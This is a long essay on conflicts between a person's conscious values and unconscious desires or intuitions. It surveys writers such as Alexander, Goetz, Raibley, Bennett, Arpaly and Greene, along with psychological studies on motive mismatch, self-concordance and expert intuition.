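This makes authenticity a poor argument for endorsing a value. Suppose the drinker's sister tells him he should stop because deep down he wants to. She may be right that he should stop. But if she thinks the wish to stop is the real him because she approves of it, she can't then treat that as another reason to approve of it. The drinker can make the same mistake about himself, though Lee and Feldman's scenarios all described changes in other people.

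We can check for this mistake by keeping the structure of the conflict and reversing its content. A guard, for example, might sincerely believe that prisoners deserve harsh treatment but keep feeling pity for them. Like the drinker, he has a conscious conviction and an impulse he would gladly lose. Many people who call the drinker's craving alien would call the guard's pity his true self, and they feel much the same about Huckleberry Finn, who can't bring himself to turn in a runaway slave. So they can't be relying on a general rule that either the conscious or the unconscious side is always the real one.

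The writer Noah Millman thought instead that, from Pierpont's own perspective, the real Pierpont was the man in conflict. Both his desires and his repression came from him, not from the devil or society. If Millman is right, Pierpont can't settle the conflict by finding out which side is really him. He would have to ask which of his values is better, or whether he can live with both.

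## Should the two sides compromise, or should one win?

The drinker could live with both values in several ways. He could allow himself whiskey only on Saturdays. He could give it up altogether and treat each craving as an obstacle. Or he could work out what whiskey does for him, perhaps making him less shy, and look for something else that does the same without making him lose his children. Writers on inner conflict have defended each of these policies, which we can call compromise, conscious rule and integration.

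### Making peace

Robin Hanson favors compromise. In the discussion of Alexander's essay on the drinker, he said he wanted people to make peace between the conflicting parts of themselves and was not taking the unconscious side. He had argued this in person with several readers, who all preferred "vigilant internal war".

A good argument for compromise is that conflict harms even the side that wins. Suppose a woman resolves to work on her novel every evening. She also wants to rest, so in a typical week she writes on two evenings and spends the other five watching television, feeling too guilty to enjoy it. If she planned to write on four evenings and rest on three, she could get twice as much writing done and some real rest as well. Even someone who cared only about the novel should prefer this plan.

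But this works only if she does write on the four evenings. If she follows the new plan no better than the old one, she will write even less than before. Each side of a compromise gives something up because it expects something in return, and it isn't obvious that a desire for rest will stay limited to three evenings.

### Can a craving keep a bargain?

In a later essay, Alexander replies that it can't. He imagines offering tornadoes a few sham villages to destroy if they will spare the real ones. The offer is silly because tornadoes don't want to destroy villages and can't agree to anything; they go where the weather takes them. Alexander thinks the unconscious mind is much the same. It will keep seeking reward and avoiding punishment whatever the conscious mind thinks the two have agreed. He therefore wants conscious values to govern.

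Conscious rule doesn't require constant repression. Alexander also compares unconscious desires to wildfires. If foresters put out every small fire, fuel builds up and the fire that finally escapes is much worse, so they now let some land burn under control. They do this to protect the forest, not as a compromise with the fire. The novelist might likewise take three evenings off because she knows that otherwise she will give up by Thursday. Her week would look the same under a compromise. But if she found that she could manage with two evenings off, conscious rule would mean taking only two, while under a real compromise she would still be obliged to take the third.

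One reader reported that bargains had worked where other methods had not, but admitted to sometimes breaking the deal and getting away with it. Another answered that unconscious parts of the mind make bad trading partners because they can't follow long or complex plans and want different things at different times.

Ordinary learning from reward could explain why such bargains sometimes work. If a man goes for a walk after every hour he spends on his tax return, the walk rewards the hour, and he will probably find it easier to sit down the next time. This requires no promise between parts of him, and it can last as long as the walks do. If he starts skipping them, his willingness to work will probably fade too, though not at once, so the bargain depends on his conscious decision to keep taking the walks.

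The tornado comparison also settles less than Alexander wants. A baby can't keep a bargain either, but her parents should still feed her, so a desire might deserve consideration even if nobody can negotiate with it. Alexander answers that the unconscious has tendencies, not preferences. This is plausible for the dieter's craving, which goes away once the cookie is gone, but less so for the rootless man's attachment to his home village, which had guided his choices for years. Alexander himself grants that conscious preferences often have little effect on what people do. Someone can sincerely believe that helping others is the most important thing in life and still give away far less than half her income.

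### Conflict among many parts

Hanson and Alexander both write as though a conflict had two sides. Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology, objected to Alexander that there is no single unconscious or single consciousness. A woman's irritation with a friend is conscious while she is annoyed with him and dormant while she is thinking how kind he is. When she deliberates, processes she can't observe also select which thoughts and memories come to mind. If she resolves to side with her conscious mind, she may side with her irritation one day and her gratitude the next. Alexander agreed that it would be better to contrast ego-syntonic desires, which fit a person's self-image, with ego-dystonic ones, which don't.

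Richard Ngo thinks that most apparent conflicts between reason and emotion are conflicts among emotions, in which people use reasoning as a weapon. A dieter who has just eaten a second bowl of ice cream may berate himself for being useless. He would probably attribute this to his rational side, though he could notice that ice cream is fattening without getting angry. In Ngo's model, the anger may come from a fear of being unattractive, and the argument about calories is a way of making that fear prevail. Ngo notes that when a child throws food on the floor day after day, some parents get angry, while others calmly pick it up and try to do a little better the next day. He asks why people can't treat themselves the way the calm parents treat the child.

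If Ngo is right, a person who tries to let reason decide may only be acting on one of her fears. Forcing oneself can also do harm that appears late. A man who makes himself work by telling himself that he is worthless without a successful career may begin to flinch from any kind of work, including work he would have enjoyed. He may even resent tasks he agrees with, just as people who would gladly do a friend a favor can resent it when the friend assumes they will. Ngo thinks people force themselves to do things far more than they would force anyone else, because the harm to themselves takes longer to show, but he doesn't conclude that they should never do it.

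The model depends on readers recognizing themselves in it, and taken literally, it replaces one hidden person inside the mind with several. It is also easy to abuse. If someone tells the dieter that his reasons are only a fear in disguise, he can't defend himself, because any reason he gives can be dismissed the same way. Some reasons are also good whatever emotion prompted them. If he has diabetes, he should probably skip the second bowl even if vanity first made him think of it.

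To integrate the two sides, he would ask why he eats ice cream. If he eats it because he is lonely in the evenings, he could call a friend instead. If he simply loves ice cream, no substitute will satisfy him, and he still has to decide how much to eat.

### Averaging two sets of values

In *averaging value systems is worse than choosing one*, Phil Goetz argues that compromising by averaging two value systems, and so caring somewhat less about the top priorities of each, usually gives a bad result. He was objecting to proposals to give an AI the average of many people's values, but the argument also applies to one person who holds two sets.

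In Goetz's model, each value has a strength, and each pair of values has a connection weight between −1 and 1. The weight is positive if the two values tend to recommend the same behavior and negative if they tend to recommend opposite behavior. The internal conflict in a value set is

conflict = −Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ,

where *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are the strengths of two values, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and the sum covers every pair. Lower scores are better. Goetz uses strengths from 0 to 1, but the following example goes down to −1, for a value that the person actively rejects.

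Let value 1 be professional success, value 2 fame and value 3 a quiet life. Success and fame have a weight of +1 because they usually call for the same behavior, and each has a weight of −1 with a quiet life. An ambitious value set that embraces the first two and rejects the third is (1, 1, −1), and its score is

−[(1 × 1 × 1) + (−1 × 1 × −1) + (−1 × 1 × −1)] = −3.

The opposite set, (−1, −1, 1), also scores −3. Suppose a woman holds the ambitious set consciously and the quiet one unconsciously. If she averages them evenly, she gets (0, 0, 0), which scores 0. If she gives the ambitious set three times as much weight, she gets (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which scores −0.75. By this measure, either original set is better than any mixture of the two.

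Goetz also gives a general proof. A patchwork set copies the strength of each value from one of the original sets, picked at random for each value. On average, a patchwork has as much conflict as the averaged set. The example has eight equally likely patchworks. Two are the original sets, which score −3, and the other six score 1, so the average is (2 × −3 + 6 × 1)/8 = 0. Goetz assumes that the values people hold conflict less than a random patchwork would, because evolution or reflection has removed some clashes. If so, choosing one real set produces less conflict, on average, than averaging them all.

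An averaged set is also likely to be unstable if people tend to change values that clash with the rest. At (0, 0, 0), moving slightly toward either of her original sets would lower the woman's score, and moving further would lower it more. She would probably end up back at one of them, and chance would decide which.

But the score rewards intensity as well as coherence. The values in the 75:25 mixture agree with one another just as they do in the ambitious set, but are half as strong. If we correct for this by dividing each score by the total size of its terms, both sets score −1. In this example, the even average produces apathy rather than conflict, since someone at (0, 0, 0) doesn't care about success, fame or quiet. A woman who wanted all three at full strength, (1, 1, 1), would be torn between them, and her score would be 1.

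A cruel value set can also score well. If the three values are dominating people, hurting them and showing mercy, with the same weights as before, then (1, 1, −1) describes a man who is cruel and entirely at peace with himself. One of Goetz's readers similarly pointed out that an imaginary agent that cares only about making paperclips has highly consistent values. Another reader considered someone who takes the average of the two sides in the abortion debate, and so thinks that abortion is bad for the fetus and that banning it is a hardship for women. She would have more inner conflict than people on either side, but the reader thought this might not be so bad, since people often avoid such conflict through bias.

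A third reader wanted his bread to be both large and cheap, though larger loaves usually cost more. He saw no reason to stop caring about size or price; he had to find the best balance. Goetz conceded that people shouldn't routinely change their values when they could change their circumstances, and said that his model fitted surface values, such as those people change when they become vegetarians. Someone else suggested a small-scale form of integration, which was to ask why the reader wanted large loaves. If he wanted to shop less often, he could buy six of the cheapest loaves and freeze five.

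A compromise can alternate between the two sides instead of averaging them. The ambitious woman could pursue success wholeheartedly from Monday to Friday and forget about it at the weekend. Goetz's argument counts against being half-hearted about everything, but it doesn't count against alternating unless her work keeps interrupting her weekends.

### What a mismatch costs

Goetz assumes that less conflict is better. Psychologists have tried to measure how much conflict harms people, often by comparing their conscious goals with their implicit motives. According to FAU's *Motives, goals, and emotional well-being*, a summary by a German research group, the two are statistically independent, so about as many people pursue goals that don't fit their motives as goals that do. If both scores are independent and follow a bell curve, they would differ by at least one standard deviation in 48% of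 people.

According to Kehr (2004), there is ample evidence that such mismatches can cause inner conflict and eventually harm well-being and health. Baumann, Kaschel and Kuhl tested this for achievement in *Striving for Unwanted Goals* (2005). Sixty-two people aged 14 to 57 rated how much they enjoyed and sought out challenges, and took a picture-story test of their implicit motive. The 39 whose two scores roughly matched had an average well-being of 0.32 on a standardized scale. The ten who valued achievement much more than their stories suggested averaged −0.69, and the 13 who valued it much less averaged −0.42. Both mismatched groups felt worse on average than the matched group, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

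In a second study of 42 patients, both kinds of mismatch were associated with more emotional and physical complaints three months later, after controlling for initial complaints. One of the printed test results must be an error, since it repeats a figure from the first study and implies more patients than took part. The other comparisons show the same pattern, but some are only borderline significant.

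These results leave open whether mismatch makes people unhappy. Baumann and colleagues favor a theory in which people who have trouble regulating their feelings under stress lose touch with what they want and may mistake other people's expectations for their own goals. On this theory, the resulting mismatch then makes them feel worse. In a third study, 32 people were randomly assigned to imagine either an accepting person or a threatening one, and then rated how much they valued achievement. Among those who found it hard to calm themselves, the ratings matched their implicit motive less closely in the threat group. This is evidence that threat can cause a mismatch, but the researchers did not manipulate mismatch to see whether it lowered well-being. Stress might make people unhappy and distort their self-descriptions without one causing the other.

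Later results are mixed. In *Directional discrepancy between implicit and explicit power motives is related to well-being*, Kazén and Kuhl (2011) studied 382 executives, using a method that distinguishes people who value something more than they enjoy it from people who enjoy it more than they value it. Managers who strove for power without enjoying it reported lower well-being. But mismatches in achievement and affiliation were unrelated to well-being, although earlier studies had linked achievement mismatches to lower well-being. Power may matter more in a manager's life. The answer may also depend on how researchers define a match. In two diary studies, people whose implicit and explicit motives rose and fell together from week to week tended to have a poorer match in their overall pattern across achievement, affiliation and power.

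Hofer, Busch and Menon (2024), in *Realization of affiliation goals, interpersonal identity development, and well-being*, note that people who successfully pursue personally meaningful goals often report greater well-being. Joachim Brunstein and his colleagues found that progress toward a goal goes with feeling better when the goal fits the person's implicit motives, but brings little benefit when it doesn't. A man who doesn't enjoy having influence could therefore win an election and be little happier for it.

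One randomized trial with 74 German students tested whether people feel better when their goals fit their implicit motives more closely. Some students learned how well their goals fitted their motives, some also did exercises to improve the fit, and the rest received neither. Six weeks later, the treated students' goals fitted their motives for power and achievement better than before. But their depressive symptoms fell only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, and other measures of well-being did not change. The students were healthy to begin with, and a trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so a smaller benefit is still possible. There is currently better evidence that mismatch is linked to unhappiness than that removing it helps.

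### Guilt and agreement

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, focuses on why people act on a value. The son who thinks he should care about the family firm might work there because his father would otherwise cut him off, because he would feel guilty if he left, because he believes the firm does some good, or because he enjoys it. When people act from guilt or to protect their self-esteem, Deci and Ryan call it introjection. If the son stays out of guilt, he has taken in his father's demand without agreeing with it. If he accepts the reason behind the demand, they call it identification and say he has internalized the value more fully.

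Ryan and James Connell reported in 1989 that schoolchildren who worked from guilt and those who worked because they thought it important both tended to try hard. But those who worked from guilt tended to be more anxious and to cope worse with failure, while those who thought the work important tended to enjoy school more. Effort alone wouldn't reveal this difference. The finding also suggests that letting the conscious value win can have a hidden downside, since it may prevail every day only because the person feels bad whenever it doesn't.

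In 1999, Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot applied the same idea to personal goals. They asked people to rate four reasons for pursuing each goal, then calculated how self-concordant it was:

self-concordance = (personal belief + enjoyment) − (outside pressure + guilt).

If the son rates his reasons for staying at the firm as 3 for belief, 2 for enjoyment, 6 for pressure and 9 for guilt, his score is (3 + 2) − (6 + 9) = −10. Sheldon and Elliot found that people with more self-concordant goals kept up their efforts longer, achieved more of what they set out to do, and gained more well-being from achieving it.

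Sheldon and Elliot measured people's reasons before those people knew how their goals would turn out, so success can't have influenced those first ratings. But confident people may both choose goals they believe in and do well at them, so their reasons may not have caused their success. The score also comes entirely from what people say about themselves, so a woman who is mistaken about what she enjoys can get a high score for a goal that doesn't fit her implicit motives. Self-concordance therefore measures whether people feel a goal is their own, which may differ from whether their conscious and unconscious values agree.

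Deci and his colleagues came closer to showing causation in 1994. They had people do a dull task, watching for dots of light on a computer screen, and varied how they presented it. Some participants heard a reason for doing it, some were told that they might find it boring, and some received instructions that avoided words such as "should" and "must". Participants who received at least two of these kinds of support later chose to spend more time on the task when they were free to stop. Among them, those who continued longest also tended to say they valued and enjoyed it. Among participants who received less support, those who continued longest tended to say the opposite, as though they were making themselves do it.

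The experiment suggests that people take on a value more fully when someone explains it and admits what is unpleasant about it, though a few minutes of watching dots are very different from a lifetime in the family firm. The novelist could try this on herself on an evening when she doesn't want to write, by admitting that she is tired and reminding herself why the book matters, instead of calling herself lazy.

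### Fitting values to feelings

In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, the philosopher Jason Raibley (2013) gives a reason for reducing mismatch that doesn't depend on its later effects. He begins with the view that a person's life goes well when she realizes goals and relationships that she cares about and identifies with. One problem case for this view is a woman with severe anorexia who refuses a piece of cake and feels dignified for it. She identifies with her wish to stay thin, but losing the wish would be better for her than satisfying it. Another is Claudia, a fictional attorney devised by the philosopher Daniel Haybron, who values wealth and status above happiness and has plenty of both. Her work leaves her anxious, short-tempered and mildly depressed, but she wouldn't trade it for teaching or painting, which she would enjoy. She is doing well by her own values, yet few people would say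 her life is going especially well for her.

Raibley argues that conscious values matter to a person's welfare because they help her function as an agent. They usually draw on a great deal of information, she can use them in planning, and they keep her going when things get difficult. But to act, she also needs drives, feelings and automatic processes, such as the hunger that makes her eat. Someone who functions well has little conflict between these and her conscious values. On this view, the anorexic woman's conflict with her hunger is bad for her in itself, in addition to any harm it does to her health.

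Raibley thinks that when a conscious value clashes with a drive or emotional disposition that can't easily change, the value should usually give way. He doesn't think people should obey every urge, though. Buying an apple on a whim does a person a little good, in his view, but only if it doesn't interfere with what she values more. The argument applies only to feelings that are hard to change, and people can be wrong about which those are. Nobody can reason herself out of hunger, but the man who is uneasy around strangers of another race might lose his unease on a mixed football team. Claudia may not have to give up wealth, since Raibley suspects that legal work is the source of her trouble, and she might be calmer getting rich another way.

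Raibley's argument is about what is good for a person, which isn't always what she should do. He discusses a political dissident who protests for democracy knowing that she will go to prison. The protest might be bad for her, but she could still be right to do it. Similarly, a man who by temperament enjoys humiliating people could reduce his inner conflict by no longer disapproving of it, but he would do better to keep disapproving and to stay out of jobs that put other people at his mercy.

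## When should one follow conscious values, and when intuition?

The man who enjoys humiliating people should side with his conscious disapproval of it. But that can't be a general rule, because some people have terrible principles and decent feelings. Anyone whose principles and feelings conflict needs signs she can check before she knows how either choice will turn out.

### Huckleberry Finn and Heinrich Himmler

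In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is a boy from Missouri, a slave state, who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. As Jim comes close to freedom, Huck starts to feel guilty. He has grown up believing that anyone who helps a slave escape is stealing, and Jim's owner never did Huck any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when two slave hunters ask whether the man on the raft is white or black, Huck can't bring himself to tell the truth and says the man is white. Afterward he despises himself for being weak.

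*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) describes Huck's choice about whether to turn in Jim, who is escaping slavery, as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Every argument Huck can think of favors turning Jim in. All he has on the other side is the sick feeling he gets when Jim calls him his best friend. Anyone who thinks people should always follow their considered principles has to say that Huck should have turned Jim in.

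Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised them for remaining decent after seeing hundreds of corpses. He called the killing a great burden, and he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions that his doctor attributed to inner conflict. Bennett concludes that Himmler felt sympathy and overrode it for the sake of principles he sincerely held. Bennett may credit Himmler with too much feeling, since a mass murderer has obvious reasons to describe himself as a sensitive man doing a painful duty. But if Bennett is right, Himmler followed his conscience, which Huck failed to do.

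Although both examples favor sympathy, Bennett doesn't think people should always follow it. A mother whose sick child clings to her and screams should still hand him to the doctor. Sympathy also comes and goes, and principles can keep a person from acting badly when she is angry, depressed or self-absorbed. Bennett suggests that principles can embody a person's best feelings, and that she should revise them when she can't bear what they lead to. The poet Wilfred Owen, for example, went into the First World War an enthusiastic soldier, and what he saw turned him into something close to a pacifist. Yet Bennett thinks that someone fighting for the Allies in the Second World War would have been right to keep fighting despite the horrors he saw.

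That soldier overrides his feelings for a principle, as Himmler did, but the soldier's principle takes account of the people he pities. He can say that winning the war will spare many others like them, and he would have a reason to stop if he learned that it wouldn't. Under Himmler's principles, his victims' suffering didn't matter, so nothing he learned about it could count against what he was doing. He had decided in advance that giving way to revulsion was weakness. People can check their own principles for this fault by asking what they would have to see or feel to give those principles up.

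Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, doubts that sympathy is as good a check on principles as Bennett thinks. When Jim says he may have someone steal his children out of slavery, Huck feels sorry for their owner, a stranger, and not for the children. Near the end of the novel, while Jim is a prisoner on a plantation, Huck lets his friend Tom Sawyer drag out the rescue for three weeks as a game. The boys hide a piece of a candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth, and fill his cabin with rats and snakes, and Huck shows no concern. Clarke argues that Huck's upbringing has shaped his sympathies as well as his principles, so his sympathies can't reliably correct his principles.

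Clarke traces the failure to Huck's decision, after lying to the slave hunters, to give up worrying about right and wrong and do whatever is easiest. Huck knew that abolitionists existed and that slavery was illegal across the river, so he could have tried to find out why. Instead he eventually decides that Jim is "white inside", which lets him help one man while still approving of slavery.

A novel can't show how often sympathy goes wrong, and critics have always disagreed about those last chapters. But Clarke also cites psychologists and philosophers who find that ordinary empathy favors people close to us and reflects our prejudices. Before relying on sympathy, a person should ask whom it leaves out. Huck might have felt differently about the children's owner if he had pictured the children.

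### Good reasons a person can't state

Bennett treats Huck's sympathy as a feeling with no reasons behind it. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, thinks Huck may have an excellent reason that he can't put into words. On the raft, Huck finds that Jim talks as he does, knows about as much, and believes in the same superstitions. He apologizes to Jim, which white people in his town would never do to a slave. He begins to treat Jim as a person like himself without ever thinking that Jim is one, and this is why he can't turn him in. On this reading, Huck deserves praise because he is moved by what makes his act right, whereas if he were only squeamish, he would have done the right thing by accident.

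Arpaly points out that some people profess liberal views but cross the road when they see someone of another race. Huck, by contrast, has racist opinions but more egalitarian reactions. Arpaly also describes a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping his classmates. Most of us would call him a good person who is bad at abstract thought. Sliwa (2016) disagrees with Arpaly, arguing that an act has moral worth only if the person knows that it is right and acts from concern for doing right.

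Their dispute is about praise, but it also matters to someone still deciding what to do. If Arpaly is right, people shouldn't dismiss a feeling merely because they can't defend it. But squeamishness and moral perception would feel much the same to Huck. Clarke adds a third possibility, that Huck has only noticed that Jim deserves somewhat better treatment than other slaves. All three possibilities explain why he lies to the slave hunters.

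Imagining other cases could help to separate the possible reasons for an intuition. If Huck can't betray Jim because Jim is a person, he should also be reluctant to betray a runaway he has never met. People can test their own reactions in the same way. A manager with a bad feeling about a job applicant can imagine hearing the same answers in a different accent. If the feeling fades, it was probably about the accent, and she should ignore it. If it stays, but fades when she imagines a less evasive answer about his last job, she may have noticed something worth following up. The test takes about a minute, though imagined reactions are only rough evidence of real ones.

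In a later paper, also called *Moral Worth*, Arpaly offers a test of what someone cares about. A clever teacher convinces two women that morality requires something that is in fact wrong. One of them does it because she cares about doing whatever is right. The other refuses, and says that if refusing is wrong, she doesn't want to be right. She cares about the people who would suffer, whether or not hurting them is called moral. Bad arguments are much less likely to mislead her than the first woman, but if her feelings were mistaken, good arguments would also be less likely to correct them.

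Careful and sincere people can hold atrocious principles. Arpaly argues that defenders of slavery and ordinary Nazis were mostly neither mad nor stupid, and that Kant sincerely held some odious moral views. So when someone's principles require her to hurt people and she recoils, her confidence in her reasoning is not much reassurance that the principles are right.

### Intuition as a learned skill

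If Arpaly's reading is right, Huck learned that Jim was a person by spending time with him, much as people learn a trade. Railton's *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014) takes a similar view of intuition in general. Railton draws on research suggesting that the feelings behind quick moral reactions come from a flexible learning system, though psychologists have often described these reactions as crude reflexes.

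His main example, which Greene (2017) retells in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, is a fictional defense attorney. The evidence in a murder trial favors her client, yet she senses that she is losing the jury. Her growing unease prompts her to drop her usual detached manner and speak from conviction, and she wins. The unease drew on years of watching juries, including much that she couldn't have described. Chess masters are a similar example from real life. After years of practice, they see good moves at once and never consider the bad ones that weaker players spend time on.

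In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, set out two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert notices predict outcomes. The expert must also have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts mostly don't, because the patterns are too weak or the results arrive too late. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide, since people can feel just as sure of worthless intuitions.

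Some parts of moral life meet these conditions fairly well. A man who teases a friend too hard sees her face fall, and after twenty years of friendships he can usually tell when a joke will hurt. Parents and teachers get thousands of lessons like this. But a voter almost never finds out how her vote affected anyone, and a donor rarely meets the people her money helped or failed to help.

Even prompt feedback can teach the wrong thing. A chess player finds out whether she has won, but people mostly learn how they have done morally from one another's approval and their own guilt. Greene therefore thinks reliable intuition requires a good trainer as well as a good range of cases. He compares it to fishing, where practice in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean but not for ice fishing in Manitoba, and a beginner also needs an instructor who knows which fish are worth catching.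 Huck's town gave him regular, emphatic feedback about slavery, which taught him to feel guilty about helping Jim. Greene thinks intuition is a reasonably good guide to getting along within a group but a poor guide to disputes between groups, because each side has trained its own members. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* likewise argues that sophisticated learning doesn't by itself make a moral intuition trustworthy.

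A small calculation shows how much the quality of the training matters. Imagine a yes-or-no question with a right answer. A woman's intuition finds that answer with probability *p* and her stated principle finds it with probability *q*, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, exactly one is right, and the chance that it is the intuition is

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)].

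Suppose her principle is right 75% of the time. On a familiar matter, where her intuition is right 90% of the time, the chance that the intuition is right when the two conflict is 0.225/0.300, or 75%, so she should usually follow it. On an unfamiliar matter, where her intuition is right only 55% of the time, that chance falls to about 29%, so she should usually follow the principle. Nobody can measure *p* for moral questions, but people can often tell whether they have had much opportunity to learn.

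### Problems that experience hasn't covered

Greene (2013), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings, which are quick but inflexible, and a manual mode, which is slow but flexible. Good judgment needs both, and conscious reasoning matters most when a problem is unlike anything that shaped our intuitions.

A habit can outlast its purpose. When psychologists train rats for a long time to press a lever for food, then make the food repellent, the rats often keep pressing because the action itself has come to seem worth doing. Greene thinks that people's horror at certain kinds of violence works similarly. Most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley that will kill five people onto a track where it will kill one. Most disapprove of pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, even if that is the only way to stop it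 and the numbers are the same. Few can give a coherent reason for the difference. Greene used to suspect an inborn response, but now thinks that most of the pattern is learned. Pushing people off high places has nearly always been a terrible thing to do, so the horror is usually a good guide, but people still feel it when they are told that the push will save five lives.

Greene grants that learning can be subtle and draw on many years of experience. But once someone has learned an intuitive reaction, she can only override it, not adjust it to suit the case in front of her.

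The same argument gives people good reason to respect the horror in real life. Nobody on a real bridge could be certain that a man's body would stop a trolley, so anyone who calculates that she should push him has probably made a mistake. Railton discusses a similar case, in which an imaginary brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception and come to no harm. People condemn them and then struggle to say why. Railton observes that the pair risked damaging their relationship, so people may have better grounds for condemning them than the arguments they give.

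People can't always tell that a problem is unfamiliar, because they seldom know what experiences formed their reaction to it. One sign is disagreement between well-informed people. If two of them react in opposite ways, at least one is wrong, and unless they can tell which, both should be less sure. Another sign is that a reaction changes when nothing important has changed. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between programs for fighting a disease that threatened 600 lives. When they described one program as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when they described the same program as one under which 400 people would die.

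Reactions can also stay the same when something important changes. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People probably pictured one struggling bird each time and based their answer on that image. Later surveys have often found that people offer more for larger benefits, though seldom in proportion. Someone who notices that her own reactions barely register scale has good reason to let arithmetic guide her donations.

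Conscious principles can do badly on strange problems too. The principle of maximizing total happiness works well enough in ordinary life but leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. On such problems, *q* in the calculation above falls along with *p*, and if both are 55%, the formula gives 50%, which doesn't help one choose.

### When listing reasons makes a choice worse

When a conflict concerns only a person's own enjoyment, deliberate analysis may do harm. In 1993, Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Some posters were reproductions of paintings, and others were humorous pictures of animals with captions. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Of these, 36% took a humorous poster, compared with 5% of the other students. About three weeks later, the students who had analyzed their reasons reported being less satisfied with their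 choice.

Wilson's explanation is that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words. It is easier to say what is funny about a cat on a fence than what is good about a Monet. They then adopt the attitude their list supports, but that attitude wears off. In an earlier study by Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students tasted five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams correlated at .55 with the rankings of trained experts, compared with .11 for students who analyzed their reasons.

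These were small experiments on minor choices, and Wilson's other work suggests that analyzing reasons does less harm when people know the subject well. They also measured success by enjoyment or by expert taste, but a juror's later satisfaction wouldn't show whether a verdict was right. The advice not to list reasons therefore fits best when a person is choosing for herself among things she can sample and can't easily say what she likes about them.

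In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues made the much bolder claim that complex choices are better left to unconscious thought, which could supposedly weigh more facts at once. They gave people twelve facts about each of four cars. Some people then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams, which kept them from doing so. The distracted group chose the best car more often. Newspapers repeated the claim as advice about buying houses.

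Later evidence does not support the claim that people make better complex decisions after a distraction than after conscious thought. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues ran the experiment with 399 people, far more than earlier studies had used, under the conditions that were supposed to favor the effect most, and found no advantage for distraction. They also pooled the earlier experiments and found that the positive results came mainly from small samples, with no reliable effect after accounting for publication bias. Taking a break from a hard decision may still help someone who is tired or angry, but there is no good evidence that her unconscious mind finds a better answer during the break than she could by thinking consciously.

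### Turning many reactions into one principle

A person with well-trained reactions to familiar cases can try to extend them to unfamiliar ones by finding a principle that covers the reactions she trusts and applying it where she has none. In his online essay *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo gives this process that name and defines it as learning to see one's earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Someone who cares about a polluted river, a cleared forest and an endangered bird may come to think of herself as an environmentalist, and then care about a wetland she has never visited.

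Scientists do something similar with beliefs, as when evolutionary theory explained many separate facts about animal behavior. They balance simplicity against fit with the data. For values, Ngo says, people balance simplicity against conservatism, the wish to keep caring about what they already care about. Utilitarians, who hold that only welfare ultimately matters, put far more weight on simplicity than most people do.

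A systematic value gives answers in cases where scattered values don't. A woman who values both honesty and kindness may not know what to tell a dying man who asks whether his son has forgiven him. If she decides that both matter only because they make lives go better, she at least knows what to consider. The drawback is that she no longer values honesty for its own sake. In Ngo's example, someone who began by valuing honesty becomes a utilitarian and starts lying whenever it is useful.

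One reader asked why anybody would make this exchange. Someone who cares about three things and finds a fourth that roughly generates them could use the fourth as a shortcut and still care about the original three. Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to keep as they are, because they don't settle what counts as lying or what to do when they clash. Another reader suggested that people can also resolve clashes one at a time, by deciding which value takes priority in each situation. Chess experts similarly learn more and more exceptions to their original rules. Resolving clashes case by case preserves more of what a person cares about, but gives her less help with new kinds of cases.

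How far people systematize their values may depend on their education. Ngo notes that many Westerners have come to judge most moral questions by whether anyone gets hurt, so they object less than others do to strange acts that harm nobody. Nobody feels much need to systematize their taste in food. As a reader remarked, the simplest set of values would be no values at all, so simplicity can't be the only aim.

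Extending a principle is also risky, because a small fault in the principle may not matter until someone applies it to a distant case. Bennett gives a terrible example from the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards. Edwards held that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime, which sounds reasonable, and that any crime against God is infinitely bad because God is infinitely excellent. He concluded that eternal torment is the right punishment for sinners. Most people would recoil and look for the mistake, but Edwards apparently didn't recoil, and wrote that the saints in heaven would rejoice at the sight of the torment.

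### Letting each side correct the other

Edwards lacked a reaction strong enough to make him reconsider his premises. In 1971, Rawls called the result of adjusting principles and judgments to each other *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts from judgments about particular cases that she makes calmly and with some confidence, and sets aside those she made when she was upset or stood to gain. She looks for principles that would yield the remaining judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she gives up whichever she finds less credible, and repeats this until her principles and judgments agree. In the wider version that Norman Daniels later defended, she also considers theories and facts, including evidence about where her reactions came from.

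Huck could have gone through these steps on the raft. He believes stealing is wrong but feels he can't send Jim back. He might give up the feeling, or he might notice that helping Jim is theft only if one person can own another, and stop believing that people can be owned. Bennett says Huck never considers this. If he had, the same reasoning would have applied to Jim's children, for whom he feels nothing. He would have used his feeling for Jim to correct his principle, and then used the new principle to correct his lack of feeling for the children.

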